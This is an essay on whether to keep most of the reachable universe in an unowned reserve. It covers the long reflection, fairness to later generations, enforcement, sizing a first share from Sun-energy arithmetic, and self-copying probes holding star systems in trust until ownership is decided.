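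The case for waiting also depends on whether people can learn without acting. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that happens whatever a government does with its land from learning that requires some development. Oil companies, for example, have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger, and the amount of action justified depends on how much is needed to learn. Astronomers can study dark energy from Earth, but people would have to fly a self-copying probe to find out whether it still works after ten years in transit. A few test flights to nearby stars would probably settle that, and they wouldn't require giving anyone title to a galaxy. The philosopher Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, also puts science before settlement, but for other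 reasons. He thinks humanity has an obligation in principle to settle space to ensure its long-term survival, but that settlements won't serve that purpose for the foreseeable future.

None of this shows how large the gain is. The few measurements on Earth give different results. According to the OECD, a study of forests in Costa Rica found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa implied that the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what people would otherwise pay for a clean-up, but it had only 158 respondents. There are no measurements for galaxies, so any figure comes from an assumption, like the 100 and 40 above.

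### What people might learn

Some of the missing knowledge is about physics, and people may learn part of it soon. If dark energy is weakening, the region people can reach may have no edge, and a division that treats galaxies as scarce would be mistaken. People also don't know what makes a star valuable. Brighter stars are worth more if future engineers can only collect starlight, but mass matters far more than brightness if they can turn any matter into energy. In that case, a treaty that divided stars by their light would have given some owners far less than it promised, and they would find out after everyone had settled.

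The philosopher William MacAskill puts more weight on ethics. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), he cites Aristotle, who devoted his life to ethical questions and still thought slavery was justified because it allowed some people to live well. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold beliefs that their descendants will find abominable. He doesn't think this concern depends on objective moral facts. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he explains that someone who rejects such facts can still worry that the future will go against the values they would hold after careful thought.

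More thought may not lead people to agree. MacAskill hopes that very well-informed people with a great deal of time would converge on an answer, and says that if they didn't, he would grow more suspicious of the idea that there was one. The essayist Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, expects that they would not converge. Following Isaiah Berlin, who thought that real goods can be incompatible, he points out that two thousand years of argument have not reconciled the classical and Christian ideals. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, reject the assumption that a society which survives will find its way to a nearly ideal future. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an online essay on human flaws in ethics and long-term strategy, leaves open whether a long effort to fix them would succeed.

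If Stocker is right, no rule is worth 100 to everybody, and the example above misdescribes the problem. People could still gain from waiting, because they would know more facts and would have had longer to bargain. But they would be looking for a compromise, and they could start looking for one now.

### People who arrive late

Future people will also have a claim to the universe, and this reason for keeping a reserve depends more on fairness than on gaining information by waiting. Even if everyone alive today knew exactly how to use the universe, they might have no right to take all of it.

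John Locke argued in 1689 that a person can come to own an unowned thing by working on it, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who drinks from a river, for example, leaves plenty for the next person. The reachable universe is finite, so dividing all of it would leave nothing unowned, but it is so large that people could divide the whole solar system and still leave almost all of it.

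Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that a strict reading of this condition rules out taking anything. The person who takes the last available plot leaves too little for the next, so they may not take it. The person before them then leaves nothing that the next may take, so they may not take their plot either, and so on back to the first. On that reading nobody could ever open a reserve, since somebody always comes later. Nozick preferred a weaker condition, that taking a thing must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. A complete division of the galaxies might well meet this condition, because people born into a society made rich by settling them could live better than if the galaxies had been left untouched, even if they owned none of them. So Locke's argument supports a reserve only if latecomers have a claim to a share of the ownership, and not merely to a good life.

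In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know their place in society, including which generation they belonged to. He thinks they would agree on a rate at which each generation saves for the next, which he calls the just savings principle. People who might live in either 2040 or 12040 would be unlikely to let the people of 2040 take every galaxy, but they wouldn't ban all early use either, since they might be among the early ones. Rawls was thinking of capital and just institutions rather than empty land, though, so a generation could perhaps do its duty by settling the galaxies and passing them on developed. But owners tend to leave property to their own children, whereas a reserve protects latecomers whose parents own nothing.

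Some of those who arrive later may not be human. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists the rights of digital beings, meaning AI systems or simulated people whose interests might matter morally, among the decisions that fast technological change could force on people in quick succession. If such beings matter, an equal division among everyone alive just before they exist would exclude what might soon be most of the population. But promising an equal share to every mind alive when the reserve opens would give people a strong motive to copy digital minds before then. The founders of a reserve would therefore need to set some rule about who counts from the start, even though they can postpone many other decisions.

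### The long reflection

MacAskill and Ord made the best-known proposal for a long wait. In MacAskill's version, humanity first reduces the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps 10 billion people spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable, without settling the stars or committing civilisation to one path. He compares this with a person who thinks for a few minutes before choosing a career. In a separate interview, he suggested a million years. AI systems could supply arguments and even new moral experiences, but he would leave the judgement to people, or hand it to AI only gradually.

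MacAskill has also considered giving each of ten billion people a ten-billionth of the universe and letting them trade, which he thinks would turn out fairly well. But he worries that there may be a correct answer about what to do with the universe, and that many of the owners would miss it.

Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), also puts safety first, then reflection, then fulfilling humanity's potential. He thinks people should be confident enough in the broad shape of their goal before each irreversible step, but not necessarily certain. More recently, MacAskill has preferred the wider idea of "viatopia", a society that is safe, keeps many moral views alive and can steer itself towards a very good future without yet knowing what that future is. The long reflection is one form such a society might take.

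Forethought's case for delaying large-scale settlement does not depend on such long periods. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, with John F. Kennedy having 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision. If AI compresses a century of technology into a decade, governments might have to decide who owns space in the same few years as they deal with all the other changes. Even a delay of 20 or 50 years would then raise the odds of a sensible choice, perhaps by more than a further thousand years would.

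Forethought also wants the limits to be explicitly temporary. Governments would have to renew them after a set period, such as 20 years, and might introduce them only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. Forethought cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every law should lapse after 19 years, and the satellite organisation Intelsat, whose founders began with interim agreements. Other countries joined the American-led project partly because its first terms weren't final.

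### Who would enforce the pause

In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) objects that a long pause would need stifling central control. He argues that societies ordinarily change through millions of people's small choices, which tend in the same direction and within a few decades add up to something too hard to reverse. To prevent that for centuries, some authority would have to supervise ordinary life far more closely than stopping a nuclear war or a pandemic would require. Hanson thinks this authority would amount to a world government. He also doubts that the pause would end. People who grew up in a static society would come to think it proper, and if ending the pause took a broad consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

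This objection is much stronger against stopping all irreversible change than against a reserve. Hanson concedes that people might manage to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times. Claims beyond the solar system are one such area. If a rule banned them, people could still change their languages, religions, bodies and governments as fast as they liked.

Waiting would still take some policing. By a simple calculation, speeding up a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in half a day, which would be hard to hide. At a tenth of light speed, the same probe needs only what a large power station produces in about five days, though a real launcher would waste much more. Inspectors would have to keep track of every company and government able to build such a launcher, which seems more like controlling nuclear material than supervising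 daily life. The burden would grow as the technology got cheaper.

Stocker thinks self-interest would lead people to break the pause. Whoever leaves first may win the galaxy, and the more likely it seems that somebody will leave, the less sense it makes for anyone else to hold back. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could enforce the pause. He also finds the plan circular, because people might need a world government to remove the risk of nuclear war, and whether to have one is the kind of question they were meant to reflect on first. The circularity is less of a problem for a reserve, which people could agree on while other dangers remain. A race to be first would threaten a reserve just as much, though countries may find it easier to give up the race before any of them knows who would win.

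Stocker considers whether very large computers could shorten the wait by doing the thinking in days. Using Bostrom's figures, he estimates that a planet-sized machine could repeat all the mental work of human history in a fraction of a second. But he doubts that philosophy is a computation of that kind, and people would still need to delay settlement while they built the machine.

A long pause might also make people worse at thinking. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who misunderstand the world lose out in war and commerce. Without such pressure, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or helped believers win arguments over resources. With no growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and moral talk would turn into propaganda. The post recommends reflecting and expanding at the same time.

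How far this applies to a reserve depends on how quickly the solar system fills up. The Sun's output is about 33 trillion times the power humanity now controls, or 45 doublings. At 3% growth a year, people would need about a thousand years to reach it, so a reserve lasting a century or two would hardly limit anyone. If output doubled every two years, as some forecasters think possible with AI, they would reach it in 90 years. After that, growth in energy use would stop for as long as the reserve stayed closed, and a 10,000-year reflection would happen almost entirely in the stagnant society the post describes.

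*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum reply to Hanson, accepts that the pause might never end but still prefers it to some alternatives, such as a disaster with AI or a slide into values that nobody today would recognise. It adds that most societies before the Industrial Revolution changed slowly, so people seem able to live that way. A commenter answers that whether humanity survives AI will probably be settled before a reflection lasting centuries gets properly under way. A reserve with an expiry date avoids much of this dispute, because people who wanted to keep it closed would have to win the argument again each time it expired.

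### If the later deciders are worse

The objection to long delays that troubles people most is that the choice passes to whoever rules later. Much of the discussion grew out of a related question, whether to prevent human extinction so that future people can decide for themselves about settling space. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, another forum post, draws on work by Brauner and Grosse-Holz and by Lukas Gloor. It argues that wise and unselfish descendants would probably settle space decently even without a pause. Indifferent or malicious ones would do the most damage and are the least likely to use a pause well, so only relatively good futures contain option value.

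The same reasoning applies to a reserve, and it changes the worked example. Suppose the later deciders will be either good, and always find the right rule, or bad. If bad deciders would pick the wrong rule and get 40, waiting beats deciding now when the chance of good deciders is above 50%. If they would waste everything and get nothing, that chance must be above 70%. If they would do as much harm as good deciders do good, −100 against 100, it must be above 85%. Someone who thinks the worst futures contain vast suffering would put the bad outcome below −100.

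One reply is that dividing the universe early may not keep it from bad rulers. Suppose a treaty in 2040 gives every person a few galaxies, and a dictator takes over the solar system in 2100. If nobody has left by then, the dictator can cancel the titles as easily as the rules of a reserve. Early division protects people only if good owners, or machines loyal to them, have already reached their galaxies and can defend them. Bad owners who did the same would be just as well protected from everyone else.

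People living through a change in values also have trouble telling whether it is for the worse. Aristotle would presumably have seen the abolition of slavery as a decline, and people who fear what their descendants will believe may be making the same mistake. This doesn't mean all change is progress, but the founders of a reserve have no neutral test to give their successors for telling which changes are. If they write their own values into its terms, they give up some of the flexibility they created it for.

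They could instead set a condition that most views share. Caleb, a philosopher who published *The Case Against The Stars* in 2026, argues that nobody should begin an effectively irreversible settlement until people have demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. Such settlement includes sending out self-copying probes, founding colonies able to expand, and seeding distant planets with microbes. This condition would not settle who should own a galaxy, so it would leave most questions open to later deciders. But it would restrain only rulers who accepted it or whom somebody could force to comply.

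Fear of bad successors is therefore a better reason to spread some of the universe among many independent owners early, and let them settle it, than to divide all of it now. If a tyrant took over the solar system, a few thousand settled star systems with different owners would survive, but a reserve that nobody had reached would belong to the tyrant.

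## How large the first share should be

If giving out some star systems early protects people against bad rulers later, the founders of a reserve have to decide how many to give out. Proposals differ greatly. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes starting with everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth. The AI 2040 team has reportedly floated 10%, which would be two billion galaxies.

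| First share | Stars in it | Equal share for each of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Solar system | 1 | About 4,000 times the power humanity now controls |
| Everything within 1,000 light-years | About 10 million | 1/800 of a star |
| A tenth of the reachable universe | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 12 billion to 1.2 trillion stars |

(The middle row is a rough estimate from the density of stars near the Sun.)

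A first share smaller than either proposal would be enough to protect against a tyrant, because a few thousand star systems lie within about 65 light-years of Earth. The other reasons for a first share mostly concern people who will keep living near the Sun, and they support much smaller shares.

### What people need

In *Eat the Sun*, Randall Munroe puts the Sun's output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. An equal share for each of eight billion people would be 4.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The multiple of 4,000 in the table is based on Ord's estimate of humanity's power use. With estimates nearer 20 trillion watts, it would be about 2,400.

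Nobody needs a full equal share of the Sun's output. Giving everyone a megawatt, roughly 100 times what the average American uses, would take one fifty-billionth of that output. If the population grew by 1% a year, equal shares would stay above a megawatt for about 2,500 years. A commenter on *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 sketch of how such shares might work, thinks one share would provide absurd luxury if used for personal consumption.

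These numbers are decisive only for people whose wants level off, meaning that each additional unit adds less than the one before and eventually almost nothing. Some evidence suggests that most people are like this. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life, with options from $10,000 to $100 billion. According to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, fewer than a quarter chose the top amount, and most chose $10 million or less. Giving everyone $10 million would take $80 quadrillion, well over a hundred times the world's household wealth, so Earth alone might never satisfy even these modest wants, though the solar system probably could.

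Economists objected that earlier work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, based on a US study that ran from 1975 to 1991, shows that human wants are insatiable. The survey can't rule this out, because it recorded what people imagine they would want, and they presumably imagined the things that money buys now. A person who could buy another thousand years of healthy life might name a higher figure.

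The critic of AI 2040 argues that owning more galaxies would allow a longer life. Living and thinking consume usable energy, and a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much of it as one. The owner of one galaxy would therefore have to die roughly a thousand times sooner than the owner of a thousand. Extra years of life might not lose their value as quickly as extra floor space in a mansion does.

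The lifespans at issue are very long, though. If people could store sunlight without loss, one person's share of the Sun's output over the next five billion years would run a human body for about 10²⁴ years, more than 100 trillion times the present age of the universe. Only someone whose wants don't level off would want more than that.

How well the solar system would satisfy someone therefore depends on how they value additional resources. The table compares an equal share of the solar system with an equal share of the whole reachable universe. The first row assumes that a person with R megawatts has a satisfaction of R/(R + 1), so one megawatt gives them half of full satisfaction.

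| How the person values resources | What the solar system gives them, compared with the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| Wants level off | All but 1 part in 48 billion |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 45 doublings out of 111, or about 40% |
| Each unit adds the same amount | 1 part in 100 billion billion |
| Only being ahead of others counts | No advantage over anyone in either case |

People in the third row have linear preferences, which means that twice as much is always twice as good to them. Total utilitarians are the standard example. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* treats such preferences as reasonably likely in the future. No first share that leaves a meaningful reserve could satisfy people with linear preferences, but they may still have a reason to prefer a small first share.

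In an example from Forethought, a million people can each spend their resources on simulations of themselves or on a common good that everybody values. Each of them cares a thousand times as much about a simulation of themselves as about the same amount of the common good, and hardly at all about simulations of others. If they act alone, they all simulate themselves. If they agree to spend everything on the common good, each of them gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain by their own values. People scattered across galaxies who each own their resources separately would find such an agreement hard to make, so there is some reason to keep most resources undivided until people have had the chance to make one.

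Making the first share larger doesn't help people who care about rank, because equal shares of any size leave nobody ahead. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that these people may compete for land near Earth rather than distant stars. People today show off by owning expensive things, not the greatest mass of things, and land near Earth will be much scarcer and more expensive. Competing for rank also wastes resources without changing the overall amount of rank, so people have a reason to agree on limits. Without such an agreement, a market could still draw them into grabbing distant stars.

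People's needs can't justify a first share larger than the solar system. A tiny part of it would be enough for people whose wants level off, while people whose wants keep growing would find a thousand star systems almost as inadequate as one.

### How fast people would use it up

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), astrophysicist Martin Elvis and philosopher Tony Milligan base their limit on growth instead of need. They propose that people should develop at most one-eighth of the solar system and leave the rest alone. One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is still more than a million times Earth's currently estimated iron ore reserves.

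"How Much of the Solar System Should We Leave as Wilderness?" proposes limiting use to one-eighth because exponential growth is hard to notice until very late. If the use of a resource grows by 3.5% a year, it doubles about every 20 years. On the paper's assumptions, people would reach one-eighth after 400 years and use up the rest in three more doublings, or 60 years.

| Years after the start | Share of the resource used |
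|---|---|
| 300 | 0.4% |
| 360 | 3% |
| 400 | 12.5% |
| 420 | 25% |
| 440 | 50% |
| 460 | 100% |

After 300 years, people would have used less than half a percent, and talk of limits would sound ridiculous. A limit at one-eighth gives them 60 years to slow down or find something else.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the 60 years of warning depends on the growth rate. If output doubled every two years, people would reach one-eighth after 40 years and have six years left. To get 60 years of warning at that speed, they would have to stop at about a billionth. The arithmetic also doesn't show that three doublings is a better choice than two or five.

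Measuring an eighth isn't simple either. Elvis and Milligan would count surface area for planets and mass for asteroids. An eighth of the surface of Mars could include all the ice that settlers can easily reach. The four largest asteroids make up more than half the mass of the belt, so a mining industry that left those four alone could consume about a third of everything else without exceeding an eighth of the total.

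The calculation behind the one-eighth limit also leaves out the Sun, which supplies nearly all the solar system's energy. If engineers turned an eighth of the asteroid belt into light collectors weighing one kilogram per square metre and placed them as far from the Sun as the Earth is, the collectors would catch about a thousandth of the Sun's output. That is more than 30 billion times the power that humanity now controls. A company could therefore obey the limit and still become far richer than all of Earth.

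According to Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?*, Elvis and Milligan would allow trades that depart from the fraction. If Mars one day had a large population, its people might use more than an eighth of the surface in return for stricter protection of the asteroid belt. Milligan calls the principle "an invitation to dialogue".

Lukáš Likavčan goes further in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). Drawing on recent findings about how the planets and life developed, he argues that conservation is a form of construction, not its opposite. He would therefore replace absolute rules with practical protocols. Such protocols fit a reserve better than a wilderness, since people who hold back seven-eighths of the solar system can admit that they are choosing a use for it and may later choose another.

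### Keeping a home for living humans

A first share might also help people think clearly about everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and similar works expect that people may soon be able to choose between a universe full of humans much like themselves and one full of something very different, such as digital minds. *Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, argues that people can't judge this choice fairly while they fear for their own lives. They will tend to adopt values under which they survive. They may also suspect that those in charge would be too ready to get rid of them, and so refuse to consider strange futures.

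The essay proposes promising everyone now alive a permanent sanctuary, either the Earth or the whole solar system, which nobody may ever use for anything else. If the best possible universe turned out to have no humans in it, keeping the promise would prevent the best use of one star system out of at least 10²¹.

That is a very good bargain if the promise is credible. Anyone who expects a government or an AI system to break it has as much reason to be afraid as before. The promise also removes only one source of bias, since people would still care about status, religion and their grandchildren. But the promise makes a reserve easier to agree on, because no one's survival would depend on what later generations did with it.

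The founders would have to decide whether the sanctuary includes the Sun. Some people who expect very capable AI also expect it to take the Sun apart within 10,000 years. The Sun contains almost all the mass within four light-years, and the maximum amount of computing a machine could do increases with the energy contained in its mass. Rival groups would each want to take that mass before the others did. Even a united civilisation might prefer storing the Sun's hydrogen to letting it burn, since it could use the hydrogen for other purposes later.

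The strongest objection to dismantling the Sun is that most people alive today would presumably hate it. Engineers could light the Earth artificially with less than a billionth of the Sun's present output, but many people want the real Sun. Settling the rest of the universe wouldn't require the Sun's mass. Sending probes to other galaxies takes very little of the Sun's energy, and people who want a star's mass for computers can dismantle one that nobody lives beside. The harder conflict is among those who stay, because if billions of people wanted to keep their biological bodies and never leave, some of them would eventually want the 99.9% of the solar system's matter that the Sun contains.

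Even if a sanctuary leaves the Sun intact, collectors on every side of the Sun would block the light that the Earth depends on. *Splitting the Sun Equally* describes a gap in the collectors facing the Earth, with heavy fees for anyone who shades an inhabited planet. The Earth catches so little of the Sun's light that this protection would barely reduce the energy available to collectors.

### Near things for ordinary wants

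*Stratified Utopia* describes a split that would satisfy everyday values near Earth and impartial ones in the distant galaxies. This would be a permanent deal based on the difference between wants that level off and wants that don't. The essay claims that 1% of the universe is enough to satisfy 99% of everyday wants, and that the other 99% of the universe is almost as good as the whole to someone with linear preferences.

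A small bargaining model shows why the two sides might agree. Each side values its preferred region at 100 and the other at 1. If they split both regions equally, each gets 50 from its preferred region and 0.5 from the other, or 50.5. If everything near goes to everyday values and everything far goes to impartial values, each side gets 100. Two standard theories of fair bargaining, one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains and one that equalises their proportional gains, recommend the second division. This result depends entirely on the assumed 100-to-1 ratio.

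*Stratified Utopia* quotes MacAskill on a similar trade, in which people with ordinary ideas of a good life turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies. On Ord's figures, the utilitarians would give up about a billionth of the starlight. If both sides accepted this trade, the first share could be as large as a galaxy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* also describes partial moral agreement combined with trade as the most likely route to a future that is nearly as good as possible.

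The essay doesn't predict that people will reach the split. It estimates a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that the two kinds of values have comparable influence, a 45% chance that the people who hold them still want different things when the time comes, and a 30% chance that the deal lasts. These multiply to about 5%.

The third of these estimates matters most for a reserve. People with everyday wants may tell an AI system to make them as much money as possible, and the AI will have no reason to stop at the edge of the galaxy. They may also come to care about digital minds and want many more of them. If they had already signed away the distant galaxies, they would regret it. Some conflicts are over the near region itself. A commenter on the essay describes one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who would find a world managed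 by AI a kind of torture. Dividing the distant stars would not help them share the Earth. The essay replies that such cases are rare, but acknowledges that it has no good answer for them.

The first share could include only nearby resources, which people would use for ordinary life, and leave distant ones unallocated for now. This gives up little, because even the nearest large galaxy would take millions of years to reach, and it leaves room for most people's wants to change.

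*Stratified Utopia* also gives a reason to make the near half permanent. If the Earth were reserved for ordinary life for a million years and then given over to impartial values, somebody would eventually convert its inhabitants into something else. Knowing this, people would have little reason to feel safe, and the sanctuary would lose its purpose.

### How a first share can decide the rest

Even a small first share can determine who gets the reserve, because the people who later decide how to divide it will have whatever power the first share gave them.

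A head start matters much more when growth is fast. Suppose two countries build collectors around the Sun, and each doubles its stock every three months. If one starts a year earlier, it stays four doublings ahead. When the unclaimed sunlight runs out, it has 16 times as much as its rival, or 94% of the total, without taking anything from anyone. If the stocks doubled every two years instead, the same lead would give it only 59%.

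Commenters on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disagree about how much this depends on space. One thinks that whoever first starts building such a swarm has a high chance of dominating everyone else, and expects this within 10 to 35 years. Another guesses that growth on Earth would produce a dominant power before anyone started building one. If the second is right, limits on the first share would come too late to prevent domination, though they would still affect how wealth is distributed among everyone else.

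*Splitting the Sun Equally* suggests that everyone should own one nine-billionth of the Sun's output. Companies could collect as much as they like, but they would have to rent other people's shares for anything above their own, at a price the owners set. The collectors would be hard to hide, so cheating would be difficult. In the example of the two countries, the leader would have to pay rent on nearly all its light. But it would still control the machines, so the rent would limit its advantage in wealth much more than its advantage in force.

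The same post points out that charging too early would hold back cheap energy, and that for a long time a company with even 10% of the Sun's unused light would do more good than harm. Rent could start once collectors caught some agreed fraction of the light. The post also lists as a benefit that its scheme leaves the stars of Alpha Centauri free, since this would encourage people to spread out. That is a defect for a reserve that begins at the edge of the solar system, because higher rent at home would increase the temptation to take what lies just outside. The founders could reduce this temptation by making clear that nobody gains title to a star by reaching it early, but somebody would have to be there to enforce the rule.

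If people can sell their shares, an equal first division may not last. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies. Most sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy. The critic of AI 2040 would therefore ban the sale of shares in space, along with indirect transfers such as using them as collateral or leasing them for a thousand years. American law already stops people from selling their organs or signing away their Social Security benefits. The ban would block some trades that both sides want, perhaps including trades of near resources for far ones. It may be better to ban only permanent sales, since a one-year rental of sunlight, for example, gives nobody lasting control.

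The rules for the first share also affect behaviour before anyone gets it. If people expect their wealth at the moment of division to fix their holdings forever, they will take reckless risks and resist safety measures that might slow them down. The critic accepts that politics may force founders to divide the first share by present wealth, and thinks this tolerable if most resources remain undivided. A smaller first share makes it more tolerable, which is a reason to limit that share to the solar system.

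Rights to use resources needn't be permanent, even if people's homes are. Licences to mine asteroids or collect sunlight could lapse unless governments renewed them. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* offers Intelsat's interim agreements as a model. They lasted nine years, and negotiations over permanent terms started after five. But a company that has become much stronger than its regulator may not accept that its licence has run out.

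Owners who profited from the first share could also buy enough computers to copy themselves many times before the reserve opens, and so claim more of it. The critic suggests treating all the copies of a person as one claimant. That is simple for exact copies, but copies that have lived apart for a century may have become different people.

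## Settling under trust before anyone owns the destination

As space expands, galaxies in a reserve move out of reach unless someone sets out for them in time, whether or not anyone owns them. People could therefore send probes first and debate ownership while the probes are on their way.

Suppose a treaty body launches a probe at half the speed of light toward the star from the earlier example, which is ten light-years away and has two rocky planets and an asteroid belt. Twenty years later the probe lands on an asteroid, builds solar collectors out of the rock and makes a few copies of itself in case one breaks. It then turns away anyone who tries to settle and waits for instructions from Earth. People there argue over who should own the star and, a century after launch, award it to a Norwegian pension fund. Their message takes ten years to arrive, so the probe starts following the fund's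 instructions 110 years after launch. The fund may never need to send a craft of its own, because a machine that can copy itself from raw asteroid could presumably build whatever its new owner wants from plans sent by radio.

As trustee, the probe keeps the system for others and may not take it for itself. Trustees on Earth have sometimes refused to give up what they were looking after, as South Africa did for decades with South West Africa, so the terms of the trust matter a great deal.

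### What a holding probe may do

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes a hypothetical civilisation that has no wish to use the universe but fills it with "police probes" to prevent unauthorised changes. The probes would be unobtrusive and, with enough backup copies, could stay in place indefinitely.

A trust needs more detailed terms than that, but its purpose implies most of them. The probe may collect energy, repair itself, keep spare copies, survey the system and defend it. These tasks take only a small share of the system's resources. Around a star like the Sun, a thousand square kilometres of collectors at Earth's distance would give the probe about a tenth of the power humanity now controls, and would use four parts in a million billion of the star's light.

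The probe may not sell or lease anything, export material, or favour whoever launched it. It may send copies to other stars only under the same terms. Most importantly, it may not create inhabitants or let any in, because that would in effect decide who owns the system. People born there would have no other home, and hardly anyone would want to evict them to honour a decision made light-years away. The same applies to digital minds, if they matter morally.

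Fuel is a harder case. A probe could slow a star's burning by lifting hydrogen off its surface and storing it, which would preserve energy for the eventual owner. But the owner might have wanted a star to look at, and taking one apart is hard to reverse. The saving is also small, because a star like the Sun burns only about one ten-millionth of its lifetime total of hydrogen in a thousand years, and about one ten-thousandth in a million years. For a reserve lasting up to a million years, the better rule is to leave stars alone.

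### What the launch would cost

The estimate of less than a minute of the Sun's output leaves out braking, which Armstrong and Sandberg include in their figures. They assume that the part of the probe that lands and copies itself weighs 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn already contains a solar-powered machine for making more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, taken from a detailed 1980 design.

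A rocket that brakes from speed v must start with a mass of

m × exp(artanh(v/c) / s)

where m is the mass that lands and s measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. Nuclear fission gives an s of about 0.04, fusion 0.084 and antimatter 0.57. Because s sits inside an exponential, a weak fuel quickly becomes hopeless. A fission rocket able to stop 30 grams from 99% of light speed would weigh more than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each fuel to a speed it can handle.

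| Fuel for braking | Speed | Mass at launch | Galaxies in range | Time to power all launches (30 g lander) | Same, with a 500-tonne lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 940 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 760 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,400 years |
| None (expansion slows the probe) | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 750 years |

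(Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, so their totals are lower than Ord's.)

The times are calculated for collectors all around the Sun that turn a third of its light into usable power, and a launcher that wastes half of that power. Machines would dismantle Mercury to build the collectors, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new batch of collectors would power more mining, so the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. A smaller project would be enough, since collectors that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light could launch the fusion fleet in about eight months.

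Armstrong and Sandberg name two weak points in their design, rocket efficiency and dust. By the formula above, a fission rocket half as efficient as they assume would weigh about 9,500 tonnes at launch instead of 31. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit the probe with the force of a grenade, so their design sends 40 probes to every galaxy in the hope that one survives. If dangerous grains were ten times as common, by the same calculation, they would need more than 700 trillion probes for each of the farthest galaxies. Slower probes have much less trouble with dust but reach far fewer galaxies.

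Stars in the Milky Way take much less energy to reach, because cosmic expansion won't carry them away while slow probes travel. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* estimates that a small probe moving at 1% of light speed has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of collectors near the Earth could gather in hours. Sending one such probe to each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would take about a hundredth of a second of the Sun's output, not counting waste and braking. At that speed, though, a probe would need a thousand years to reach even a star ten light-years away.

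If the machines turn out to be small, the energy needed to launch them is no obstacle. If they weigh hundreds of tonnes, launching them all would take all of the Sun's usable power for centuries, and the people living around the Sun would presumably object.

### Whether a later decision can still arrive

A probe can hand over a star system only if it receives the decision about who owns it. The decision travels at light speed, so it usually catches up with a slower probe even if it is sent later. If it leaves T years after a probe travelling at speed v, it overtakes the probe T/(1 − v/c) years after the probe's launch. A probe that reaches its destination before then has to wait for the decision, while at more distant destinations the decision arrives first.

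| Decision leaves after | Distance beyond which it arrives before a probe at 50% of light speed | The same for a probe at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 100 light-years | 9,900 light-years |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 light-years | 99,000 light-years |
| 10,000 years | 10,000 light-years | 990,000 light-years |

The nearest large galaxy is more than two million light-years away, so even a decision made after 10,000 years of reflection would reach every large galaxy beyond the Milky Way before any probe did. Probes would have to hold only the Milky Way's stars in trust for a long time, and cosmic expansion never carries those stars out of reach. Someone who worries only about expansion could therefore send probes to distant galaxies now and leave the Milky Way empty, with almost no need to hold anything in trust.

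A probe launched before ownership is decided would have trouble receiving the decision in flight. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes have a cross-section of one square centimetre while crossing intergalactic space, to avoid dust, and an antenna that size could hardly pick up a signal from millions of light-years away. The probe would probably have to land and build a large receiver first, and people at home would have to keep transmitting the decision for as long as probes were still arriving.

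For the most distant galaxies, the question is whether a message can arrive at all. A signal sent T years from now gets about T light-years less far than the 16.5 billion that one sent today can cover. Ord's rule that a craft at half of light speed gets half as far as light holds for craft that keep topping up their speed. A probe that coasts does worse, because as space stretches it loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for coasting probes therefore leave a wide margin for late messages. (The table uses their cosmology, in which light itself gets 15.5 billion light-years. The last two columns are worked out from their model.)

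| Launch speed | Farthest galaxy reached | Share of the volume light can reach | Latest time a decision could leave and still reach them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light-years | 2% | 21 billion years from now |
| 80% | 7.6 billion | 12% | 11 billion years |
| 99% | 13.3 billion | 64% | 2 billion years |

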